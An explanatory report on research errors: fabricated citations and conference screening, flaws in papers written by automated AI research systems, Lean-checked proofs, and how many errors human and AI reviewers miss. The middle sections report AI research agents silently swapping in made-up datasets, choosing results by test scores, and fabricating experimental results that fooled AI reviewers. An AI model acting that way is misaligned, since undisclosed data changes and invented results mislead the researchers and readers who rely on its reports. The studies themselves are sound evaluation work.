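Conferences have begun to screen papers and reject those with confirmed fabrications. For ICLR 2026, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000 for people to check, according to Naddaf and Quill. At least three people looked at each paper with a flagged reference, and authors could appeal. The organizers described the false alarm rate as significant, and ICLR (2026) gives translated titles as an example. They rejected 779 of the 19,525 submissions for rule violations of all kinds, but would not tell *Nature* how many of those rejections were for fabricated references.

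The organizers of ACL 2026 checked accepted papers again just before publication. Reviewers had already caught many fabrications in submissions, but ACL announced that the final check found more than 100 additional papers with nonexistent references. Senior organizers confirmed each case before rejecting the papers. ACL's leaders later decided that any resubmissions would have to go through the normal process.

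Sakai and colleagues oppose such penalties. They argue that authors can introduce false references by accident, that the conferences accepted these papers for their contributions, and that a checking tool for authors would prevent most of the errors. But authors need a reason to use the tool, so a conference could offer it at submission and reject only papers that still contained fabrications afterward.

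Other penalties are harsher. According to Tay, a data specialist at the Singapore Management University library, arXiv now bans authors for one year when their paper clearly shows that they did not check an AI tool's work, for example by citing sources that do not exist. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, rejected about a quarter of roughly 100 submissions in January 2026 over fake references and does not let the authors resubmit those papers. But publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers already published at the time of Topaz and colleagues' audit.

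Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of their screening program at about $0.04 per paper, or roughly $210 for all the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Having people check the references it flags costs more. *HALLMARK* (2026) points out that developers have released many checkers without testing them on the same data, so it is hard for a conference to choose one that would limit this manual checking.

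The evidence that screening works is limited. ACL's final check kept fabricated references out of more than 100 published papers. But neither ACL nor ICLR has reported how many fabricated references its checks missed, and measuring that would require an independent search of the papers that passed. The rising biomedical rate in early 2026 is not evidence against the new checks, since most of those papers would have gone through review before journals adopted them.

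Authors can also avoid the problem by using AI search tools made for researchers. Tay tested 100 references from such tools and found that they almost never produce a made-up source, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to produce the references. Spinellis proposes in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* that conferences reduce the demand for references by asking for less discussion of earlier work and accepting a saved record of an AI-assisted literature search.

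Neither change would stop authors from citing a real paper for a claim that isn't in it. Zhao and colleagues believe this error is more common than fabrication.

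## Errors in research done by AI systems

AI can put errors other than fabricated references into a paper. An automated research system also runs the experiment, so an early mistake can reach the finished paper without anyone seeing it.

### How errors build up

*Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) describes four stages in the AI Scientist, an early system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. The system generates an idea, writes and runs code for the experiments, analyzes the results, and writes the paper. Other systems follow much the same order, often with a separate literature search.

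An AI system can make errors at every step of a research project. In an invented example, a system tries to improve a program that identifies birds by their songs. Other researchers may have tested its idea years ago. The system may miss the best existing program in its literature search and compare its own with a weaker one. Its code may put recordings of the same bird into both the training data and the test data, which lets the program recognize individual birds instead of species. If the experiment takes too long, the system may switch to a tenth of the recordings. It may then try 20 versions of the program, keep the one with the best test score, and write a paper that reports only that version and claims to use all the recordings. The paper could be well written and show no sign of these errors.

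Suppose that a study has ten steps and that the system gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is:

0.95^10 = 0.60

So 40% of the studies contain at least one error, unless something catches it. The result changes quickly with the reliability of each step:

| Chance that each step is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 35% |
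| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.5% | 95% |

Checking research after each step can increase the share of studies without errors. Suppose a study has ten steps, and an AI system gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. About 60% of studies would then have no errors. If a check after each step found and repaired half of the errors, each step would end up right 97.5% of the time, and about 78% of studies would have no errors. A single check at the end that rejected half of the flawed studies would pass about 60 sound studies and 20 flawed ones out of every 100, so a quarter of the accepted studies would be flawed.

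Like false citations, real errors probably cluster within studies, because a system that misinterprets the question will get several steps wrong. Some errors also don't affect the conclusion.

### The first automated papers

Sakana announced the AI Scientist in 2024 and put the cost of a paper at about $15. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) reports an independent test of the system, and *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. Five of the twelve experiments the system proposed failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to manuscripts, but four of these contained wrong or invented numbers, so at most three of the twelve ideas became papers with correct numbers. The system also presented established techniques as new, and its papers covered the existing literature poorly.

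The second version of Sakana's AI Scientist, from 2025, explores many branching experiments and doesn't need a human-written code template. Sakana submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organizers' agreement. One scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. Workshops usually accept a larger share of papers than the main conference, and this one welcomed negative results, which the paper reported. The reviewers judged the manuscript, so their scores are weak evidence about the code behind it.

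*MLR-Bench* (2025) tested AI models and a coding agent on research tasks taken from workshops at machine-learning conferences. The models produced coherent ideas and well-structured papers, but the coding agent's experimental results were fabricated or invalid in about 80% of cases, so the quality of the writing was a poor guide to the quality of the experiment. The systems tested date from early 2025 or before, so the rate shouldn't be applied to current ones.

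### Four faults that a paper can hide

Invented numbers are fairly easy to expose by rerunning the code. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four faults that a rerun may not reveal: choosing datasets that favor the system's method, letting test data leak into training, reporting whichever measure of success looks best, and trying many versions but reporting only the best one.

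Researchers tested Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist on a puzzle they had invented so that the systems could not have seen the answers in training. Each item is a row of colored shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the correct response is "accept" or "reject". For instance, the rule might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to develop a program that learned the rule from examples.

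To test how AI systems choose datasets, Luo and colleagues gave each system a list of 20 datasets, in random order and under random names, and asked it to pick four. The datasets had five levels of difficulty, from easy to extremely hard. In half of the runs, the systems also saw the best existing score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. The AI Scientist chose easy datasets 47% of the time when it saw these scores and 18% when it didn't. An even spread across the five levels would be 20%. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty. In 82% of the runs where it saw the scores and chose any dataset, it took the first four on the list. Because the order was random, this arbitrary choice doesn't bias the results in the method's favor.

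To test for leaked data, Luo and colleagues reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should score about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test data in training.

In 20 runs, the AI Scientist reported a score of 100% three times and 97% once. Luo and colleagues inspected the runs and found that the high scores arose because the system had replaced the supplied dataset with one it made up, or used only part of it. It had not trained on the test data. It changed the dataset in five runs, and the papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper. One reason recorded in its logs for making up a dataset was faster training. Without disclosure, a reader would take the scores as results on the full dataset.

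To test for the third fault, Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colors. They added wrong labels that lowered one measure more than the other, and recorded which measure each system reported. Neither system consistently chose the one with the higher score. The order in which the instructions listed the measures influenced Agent Laboratory's choice. With the shape measure first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even when the wrong labels had lowered it. With the color measure first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and used others instead, including some it had devised.

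### Picking the winner afterward

The strongest evidence of bias concerned the selection of results. Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They train a program on the training data, use the validation data to choose between versions, and run the chosen version once on the test data.

Testing several versions of a method and reporting the highest score makes the method look better than it is. Suppose that 20 versions of a program all have a true accuracy of 70%. On a test of 100 items, some will score above 70% by luck, and the best will score about 79% on average. On a test of 10,000 items, the best will score only about 71%. The size of the error depends on the number of test items as well as the number of versions tried.

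Both systems score their own experiments to decide which to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five completed experiments, ranked in the same order by their training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and had the systems choose again. A system that ignored test scores would make the same choices both times.

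| System and experiment chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| AI Scientist, best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| AI Scientist, worst in training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

With the scores reversed, the AI Scientist chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results about half the time. This shows that test scores influence what these systems select. It doesn't show how much this inflates the results in their papers, because validation and test scores normally agree far better than they did in the reversed sets.

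Human researchers also select favorable results, and Luo and colleagues did not give them the same tests. But an automated system can run many more experiments in a day than a person can, which gives it more chances to get a favorable result by luck.

### What an auditor needs to see

Luo and colleagues then built an automated auditor from the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each of the four faults, they tested it on 200 projects, half of which had the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They first gave it only the finished paper, and then also the code and the logs of every experiment.

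| Fault | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly chosen datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Picking results afterward | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did no better than guessing when given only the paper. Results picked afterward are hard to detect from the paper because it describes one experiment, and only the logs show that there were 20.

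The size of the improvement is less certain. Leaked data and misused measures were rare or absent in the systems' real projects, so Luo and colleagues added these faults by hand. To add leaked data, they describe changing the code and the logs. If they left the paper unchanged, the auditor could not have found the fault in it, whereas a real leak might have produced a suspiciously high score.

Even with all the available material, the auditor flagged 78% of the faulty projects but also 30% of the sound ones. If one project in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the auditor's flags for that fault would be correct. It could help an editor decide which papers to examine more closely, but it isn't accurate enough to reject papers on its own. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a newer version of the study with somewhat better figures of 53.7% from the paper alone and 81.5% with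 the records.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. AI reviewers that see only the manuscript may add little protection. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe an experiment called BadScientist, in which AI agents wrote papers about experiments that never took place. AI review systems accepted up to 82% of the papers. Some noted concerns about integrity but still gave scores high enough for acceptance.

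### Audits of newer systems

Auditors had access to the code in several audits from 2026. *ScientistOne* (2026) examined 15 papers from each of five systems. The auditors reran the experiments to see whether the results matched the reported scores, and checked whether the code used the method described in the paper. For most of the checks, people confirmed the faults found. The table shows three of the five systems.

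| System | Scores that matched | Papers that broke the task's rules | Invented references | Papers whose method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| AI Scientist, second version | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |

ScientistOne's own developers ran this audit. They acknowledge that the AI Scientist was not designed for this kind of task, and advise against comparing it with the other systems on rule-breaking or whether the method matched the code. The AI Scientist's low share of matching scores is still a concern. One mismatch came from a paper that reported a cost in dollars while the official program calculated a combined score, so a number can fail this check without being invented.

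Getting the same score when rerunning the code is limited evidence that the score is valid. If the code leaks test data into training, a rerun will repeat the leak and give the same inflated score.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, measured "claim drift", a mismatch between a claim in a system's report and the source, code or experiment it is supposed to rest on. Their own system, XCIENTIST, was designed to keep its claims tied to the evidence, but still had drift rates between 3.6% and 16.7% in three areas of research. Three other systems did worse in every comparison. As with ScientistOne, the winner's developers chose what to measure and had built their system to do well on it, so the rates for the winning systems are more informative than the rankings.

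Pressure to finish may contribute to errors. SciIntegrity-Bench, another test that Liu, Wang and colleagues describe, put AI systems in situations where completing the task conflicted with research integrity. The systems failed or produced flawed work in 34.2% of 231 runs. The situations were deliberately difficult, so the rate should be lower in ordinary research.

### Findings and interpretations

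The kind of statement matters too. Kosmos, a system for scientific discovery, spends up to 12 hours analyzing a dataset and reading papers, then writes a report that links each statement to code or a source. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, had scientists check 102 statements from three of its reports. They judged 79.4% accurate overall, but the rate varied by type:

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
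|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining several findings | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

The sample of interpretations is small, and their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The pattern still makes sense, because a scientist can rerun an analysis or open a cited paper, but an interpretation can be wrong even if every finding behind it is right. Interpretations are also what most readers want from a report. The position paper *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses a related fault, in which AI systems defend general claims that their own data contradict.

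### Correct answers to the wrong question

Errors in mathematics are easier to classify because there are no experiments to fake or data to leak. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Google DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős that an online list marked as open. Aletheia checked its own attempts and discarded most. Human experts then reached a verdict on 200 of the remaining solutions.

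Of 200 AI-generated answers to questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 137 were wrong. Another 50 were mathematically correct but did not answer the question Erdős had meant to ask, for example because they exploited a loophole in its wording. The remaining 13 correctly answered the intended question.

According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), eight of those 13 already had solutions in the literature and five seemed to be new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts the number of open problems solved at four. By either count, about 2% of the solutions that had passed Aletheia's own checks solved an open problem. The models of late 2026 are far stronger, so the proportion of wrong proofs is out of date, but the distinction between wrong, correct and useful still applies.

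Novelty is hard to judge because nobody knows the whole literature. The list of Erdős problems had 685 open problems at the end of October 2025, and *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports finding published solutions to ten that the list had not marked as solved. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems, and a computer checked the proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* points out that one of these problems, number 397, had already appeared in 2012 as a question in China's selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the result was not new.

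### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so about 9% led to a published result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

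OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error in one invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By October 10, another 14 papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics.

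Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, and including repairs brings the total to 2.4%. Both figures are minimums because they come from the first few days, when specialists could have read only a small part of the collection closely. They are hard to compare with the 68.5% of Aletheia's solutions that were wrong, because OpenAI chose which of its model's attempts to publish.

The withdrawals show that errors can build up across papers as well as within them. One of the most important results in the collection concerns Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether a general procedure can determine if an equation has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof depends on two other papers from the same release, so a serious error in either would undermine it.

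### What a machine-checked proof establishes

About 45% of the 722 papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. None of the three withdrawn papers did. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the ones before it, so it rejects an argument that a sign error has invalidated.

This is like checking the work after every step in the ten-step example and catching almost every error. A proof can have thousands of steps without becoming less reliable.

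However, as with proofs about software, the computer checks only the statement it is given. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. One might write the theorem as follows:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

A Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that covers all natural numbers is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept a correct one-line disproof of that statement, but the disproof would not apply to Fermat's theorem, which is about positive integers.

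The Lean code released with a paper sometimes proves less than the paper claims. Xena estimates that for 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and said it would add more code over time. Still, a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

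Someone who knows Lean can usually compare a statement with the paper quickly. One of OpenAI's strongest results, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, has a 199-page proof but a nine-line statement that uses Lean's standard definition of the function. Other statements are much harder to check. Axiom, an AI company, produced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked them all. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a mistake would probably have made the theorem false and impossible to prove.

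The code also has to run. Anthropic's machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the Xena post reports that an attempt to check it ran out of memory. The check succeeded after Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Finally, the kernel itself can have bugs, which could let a false proof through. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes several that AI tools found in 2026. Lean now includes four additional kernels, and the same false proof is very unlikely to get past them all. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that its checking method is sound. Breitner created it with Claude's help, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how mathematicians used it in November 2026 to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to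 exploit a kernel bug without being asked to.

These risks are small compared with those of an unchecked proof. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the statements in OpenAI's Lean code with those in the papers, but Xena had no reason to expect the proofs to fail.

### Why experiments are harder to check

Automated auditors can check parts of experimental science too. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) separates three jobs for them: checking the code, checking that the reported results follow from it, and checking the data. Researchers can measure how well an auditor does each job only if they know the right answers in advance. The study got these answers by using numerical tests written by scientists for the code, rerunning programs for the results, and planting faults in the data.

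Tests like these are less reliable than a proof. Independent experts examined the scientists' tests and found contradictory instructions, reference answers that nobody could reproduce, and margins so narrow that correct solutions failed. Some of the code that the study judged faulty may therefore have been correct.

If an AI system runs 1,000 experiments and reports only the one that worked, the result may be luck, whereas a valid proof remains valid even if the model failed 999 times before finding it. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's work for only ten of its proofs. This makes it harder to learn how the model works but doesn't weaken the proofs that Lean has checked. A similar gap in the records of an experiment would hide selective reporting, the fault that Luo and colleagues found most clearly.

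No program can fully check whether an experiment measured the right thing, or whether the question was worth asking. In the bird example, the code could be flawless and the results reproducible, but if all the recordings came from quiet forests, the study would be weak evidence about identifying birds in a city. Someone who knows the subject has to notice that problem. AI judges may not be a good substitute for that person yet, at least for recognizing new ideas. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which people were more likely to select the proposals that human experts had rated as more novel. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did not show this preference.

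## How many errors human reviewers miss

Software, court filings and research papers all depend on people to catch errors that automated checks miss. How often people miss these errors is hard to measure because the total number of errors is usually unknown. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that planted errors in medical papers, in which reviewers missed about 70% of them.

### Estimating what nobody found

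The most direct way to measure how many errors reviewers miss is to plant errors in papers and count how many the reviewers report. The result depends heavily on which errors the researchers plant. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was so easy that the results did not distinguish between the models. Litvak then made the errors harder, partly by deleting information that a careful reviewer would ask for.

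Researchers can also recheck work that has already been reviewed and count what the first reviewers missed. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomized trials. The second check can miss deficiencies too, so the true share may be even lower.

People find other errors when they use the work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected such bugs from open-source projects and traced each one from its fix back to the pull request that introduced it. They also collected bugs that reviewers had caught before merging. In a sample of 40 of the collected bugs, they judged that 37 were real and could have been detected by a reviewer. Finding bugs through use can take years, and it misses those that nobody runs into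 or reports.

Comparing two independent reviewers gives an estimate without planting anything or waiting. Suppose one finds 12 errors in a document, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests a detection rate of about half. If 10 errors are half of the total, the total is 20:

total errors ≈ 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors out of an estimated 20, so they missed about 4. With such small numbers, the estimate depends a lot on how many errors both reviewers found. The estimated total would be 24, with 7 missed, if they had 5 errors in common, and 15, with 1 missed, if they had 8.

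The formula assumes that an error one reviewer finds is no easier than average for the other to find. In practice, obvious errors are easy for both to find. Suppose a document has 10 easy errors and 10 hard ones, and each reviewer finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each will find 10 errors on average, with about 6.8 in common, so the formula gives a total of 14.7 instead of 20. This implies that the reviewers missed one or two errors, when they missed about seven. Errors that neither reviewer could find don't affect the estimate.

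Litvak's test shows how much AI systems can overlap in the errors they miss. The best of 11 systems found 71 of the 100 planted errors and the worst found 30. If the systems had missed errors independently of one another, they would almost certainly have found all 100 between them, but every system missed the same seven, all of which were omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence.

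The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers look for different things. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared where people and AI systems commented on 70 machine-learning papers. In an average paper, both commented on about 7 paragraphs, people alone on another 9, and AI systems alone on another 15. The formula would give an estimate of about 50 problem paragraphs per paper. But people focused mostly on matters such as novelty and scope, and the AI systems on technical details, so the small overlap is weak evidence of how many problems both missed. Some of the comments may also have been wrong.

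### Planted errors in medical papers

In 1998, Fiona Godlee of the BMJ, a medical journal, and two colleagues published an experiment in which they inserted eight errors into a paper the journal had been about to publish. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and 221 responded. The median reviewer found two errors, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or making reviewers sign their reports, did not change how many errors they found.

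Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2008 with similar results. They added nine major errors to each of three reports of randomized trials and asked 607 BMJ reviewers to assess them, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *Keep calm and carry on* states that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each report and found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or 29% to 33%.

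Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If three reviewers each found 30% of the errors independently, together they would find 1 − 0.7³ = 66%. The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are hard for anyone to spot.

Even with a low detection rate, reviewers might have rejected these papers, because someone who has found two fatal flaws may recommend rejection without listing the other seven. Missed errors are more worrying in accepted papers, because authors correct only what the reviewers mention.

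### Planted errors in code

The evidence on code is thinner. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed 12 small programs containing 48 planted issues. Most of the issues made the code harder to maintain, and the rest were faults in how it worked. Each developer reviewed up to three programs under different conditions: with no help, starting from a review by ChatGPT, or starting from a review that listed every planted issue, which the researchers presented as AI-generated.

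With ChatGPT's review, developers found more minor issues than they did without help, but no more serious ones. They kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT had raised, and mostly looked at the parts of the program it had pointed to. Reviewers working alone varied much more in where they looked. If an AI reviewer overlooks a serious bug, a person who starts from its comments may be less likely to check the code that contains the bug.

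Even developers who were given the complete list of planted issues saved no time, because they still had to check each comment against the code. The programs had at most 528 lines and ChatGPT ran on GPT-4, so the experiment is better evidence of how people divide their attention than of how good current AI reviewers are.

### Errors left in published papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for errors that had got past ordinary peer review in 2,500 published papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the AI journal TMLR. GPT-5 looked only for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as an invalid step in a proof or a miscalculated number in a table, and a second GPT-5 check removed doubtful cases. The system flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

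Some of these flags were false alarms. The researchers examined all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. The system also missed errors. When the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, it found 60% of them. Together, the two rates give a rough estimate of the true number:

errors per paper ≈ 4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 6.5

This estimate could be far off. All 60 papers had at least one flag that the system rated as potentially serious, so the share of false alarms may differ in other papers. The planted mistakes may also have been easier or harder to find than real ones.

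Most of the mistakes were minor. People judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes potentially substantive, meaning that they could change a result or mislead a typical reader, even though the papers were chosen for having a mistake flagged as potentially substantive. One paper gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million.

The average number of flagged mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The number also rose when the system read only the first ten pages, so longer appendices don't fully explain the increase. AI writing tools may have contributed, but the study did not record which authors used them. Reviewers were also under more pressure as the field grew. ICLR received 1,013 submissions for 2018 and 19,619 for 2026.

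These results don't give the reviewers' detection rate, because nobody counted the errors that reviewers caught before publication.

### Whether people understand work that AI did for them

The planted-error experiments with human reviewers used work that people had written. AI-made work could be harder to check if the person responsible for it understands it less well.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026, reports a randomized trial with 52 mostly junior software developers. The participants were learning Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. They had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, and half of them could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors in code,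 reading code and the ideas behind the library.

People who had used AI scored 50% on average, and those who had coded by hand scored 67%. The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which may be how they learned to recognize them. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

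Scores depended on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
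| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

The groups are very small, and participants chose their own approach. People who ask for explanations may be more interested in learning, so the table doesn't prove that asking questions would have helped the others.

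The trial measured understanding a few minutes after the task, and all the participants were learning something new. It did not test whether people could find errors in code that AI had written for them. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce understanding more than chat assistants do, because agents require less involvement. The trial provides little evidence about maintainers who review strangers' pull requests, because they never had the understanding that comes from writing the code, whether a person or an agent wrote it. But a developer who submits code written with AI may be unable to tell the maintainer why a line is there.

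In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners who had experience with AI-written pull requests. Of these, 29.3% said unclear ownership was a reason to pause a review when AI had written the code, compared with 14.6% when a person had.

### Whether reviewers become less careful

People may also check less carefully when they trust the tool or are busy. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites older research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they have other tasks, as developers running several agents usually do. It also cites a study in which developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes treated passing tests as evidence that the code was correct.

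Awan looked for such complacency in the study of 669 developers. Their reviews became faster and more permissive, but so did reviews in projects without agents. The developers' other habits did not suggest carelessness. After agents arrived, they wrote about as much code as before, tested slightly more by all three measures, and wrote pull request descriptions that were 76.8% longer.

The study doesn't show whether reviewers were missing more errors. They might have approved more changes because the code had improved, because they had too much to read, or because standards had slipped everywhere. Longer descriptions are also hard to interpret, because they can help a reviewer understand a change or make a faulty one look well thought out.

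Experiments have tested whether believing that AI wrote the code affects how people review it. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision labeled as human or AI. According to Rahman and colleagues, the label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Rahman and colleagues also describe a smaller experiment with 28 participants, in which being told that a language model had written the code led people to do some kinds of checking more thoroughly.

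Projects that adopted Cursor or coding agents became more complex. If complexity makes reviewers miss errors, agents may lead them to miss more, even when they are suspicious of agents. But nobody has shown that the added complexity led reviewers to accept more faulty changes.

In the survey, 61.1% of practitioners said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request than a human-written one. If they still had doubts, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. These answers may reflect what reviewers think they should do rather than what they do. The experiment with 385 developers found no clear sign that an AI label made them stricter, and developers have also misjudged how much time AI saves them and how secure their AI-assisted code is.

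Fluent writing and deadlines are plausible reasons why reviewers miss errors in AI-made work, but the evidence is indirect because none of these experiments isolated the effect of either.

### What AI reviewers find

AI reviewers were weak until recently. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early test in which language models found the planted error in 7 of 13 short computer science papers. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT, using GPT-4, with people who had reviewed 240 pull requests. ChatGPT suggested about 2.4 times as many changes but found only 10% of the problems that people had raised. About 40% of its additional comments identified meaningful problems.

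Newer AI models find more bugs than older ones. Yang and colleagues gave AI reviewers 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in its five most important comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from about five months earlier.

People had caught half of these bugs during review and discovered the other half only after merging. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second, so the bugs that people had missed were harder for the AI reviewer too. If 100 bugs reached review and people caught 50, Claude Opus 5 would catch about 32 of the remaining 50 at the second rate, and 18 would escape. More would probably escape in practice, because the second group includes only bugs that somebody eventually noticed.

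The models scored up to 25.5% lower on 800 tasks from one company's private projects than on tasks from open-source projects. Recognizing many of the bugs in the private projects required knowledge of the project beyond the changed lines. The models may have seen some of the open-source projects in training, but they could not have seen the private code.

*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports a much lower rate. The strongest code review agent it tested detected about a third of known defects. The two tests used different bugs and different agents, so neither figure is a general detection rate for AI review.

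AI reviewers of scientific papers score about as well as AI reviewers of code. Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields, and the best combination of model and review software found 71.6% of the errors. It found 85% of the flaws in experiments but only 47% of small changes to formulas, such as a reversed sign.

These rates are more than twice those of the BMJ's reviewers, but they do not show that AI is twice as good as people, because the papers and errors were different. An AI model also chose and wrote the errors that Nguyen and colleagues planted, and it may have produced more of the kinds that other models detect easily. In the same group's test of where reviewers commented, people raised many concerns about papers' purpose and novelty that no AI system raised.

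AI reviewers sometimes check things that people skip, such as the code behind a paper. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, one scientist said that checking the code fully confirmed an AI reviewer's claim of a data leak. Some of the scientists used Claude Code to judge whether an AI reviewer's criticism was right.

### False alarms and unread comments

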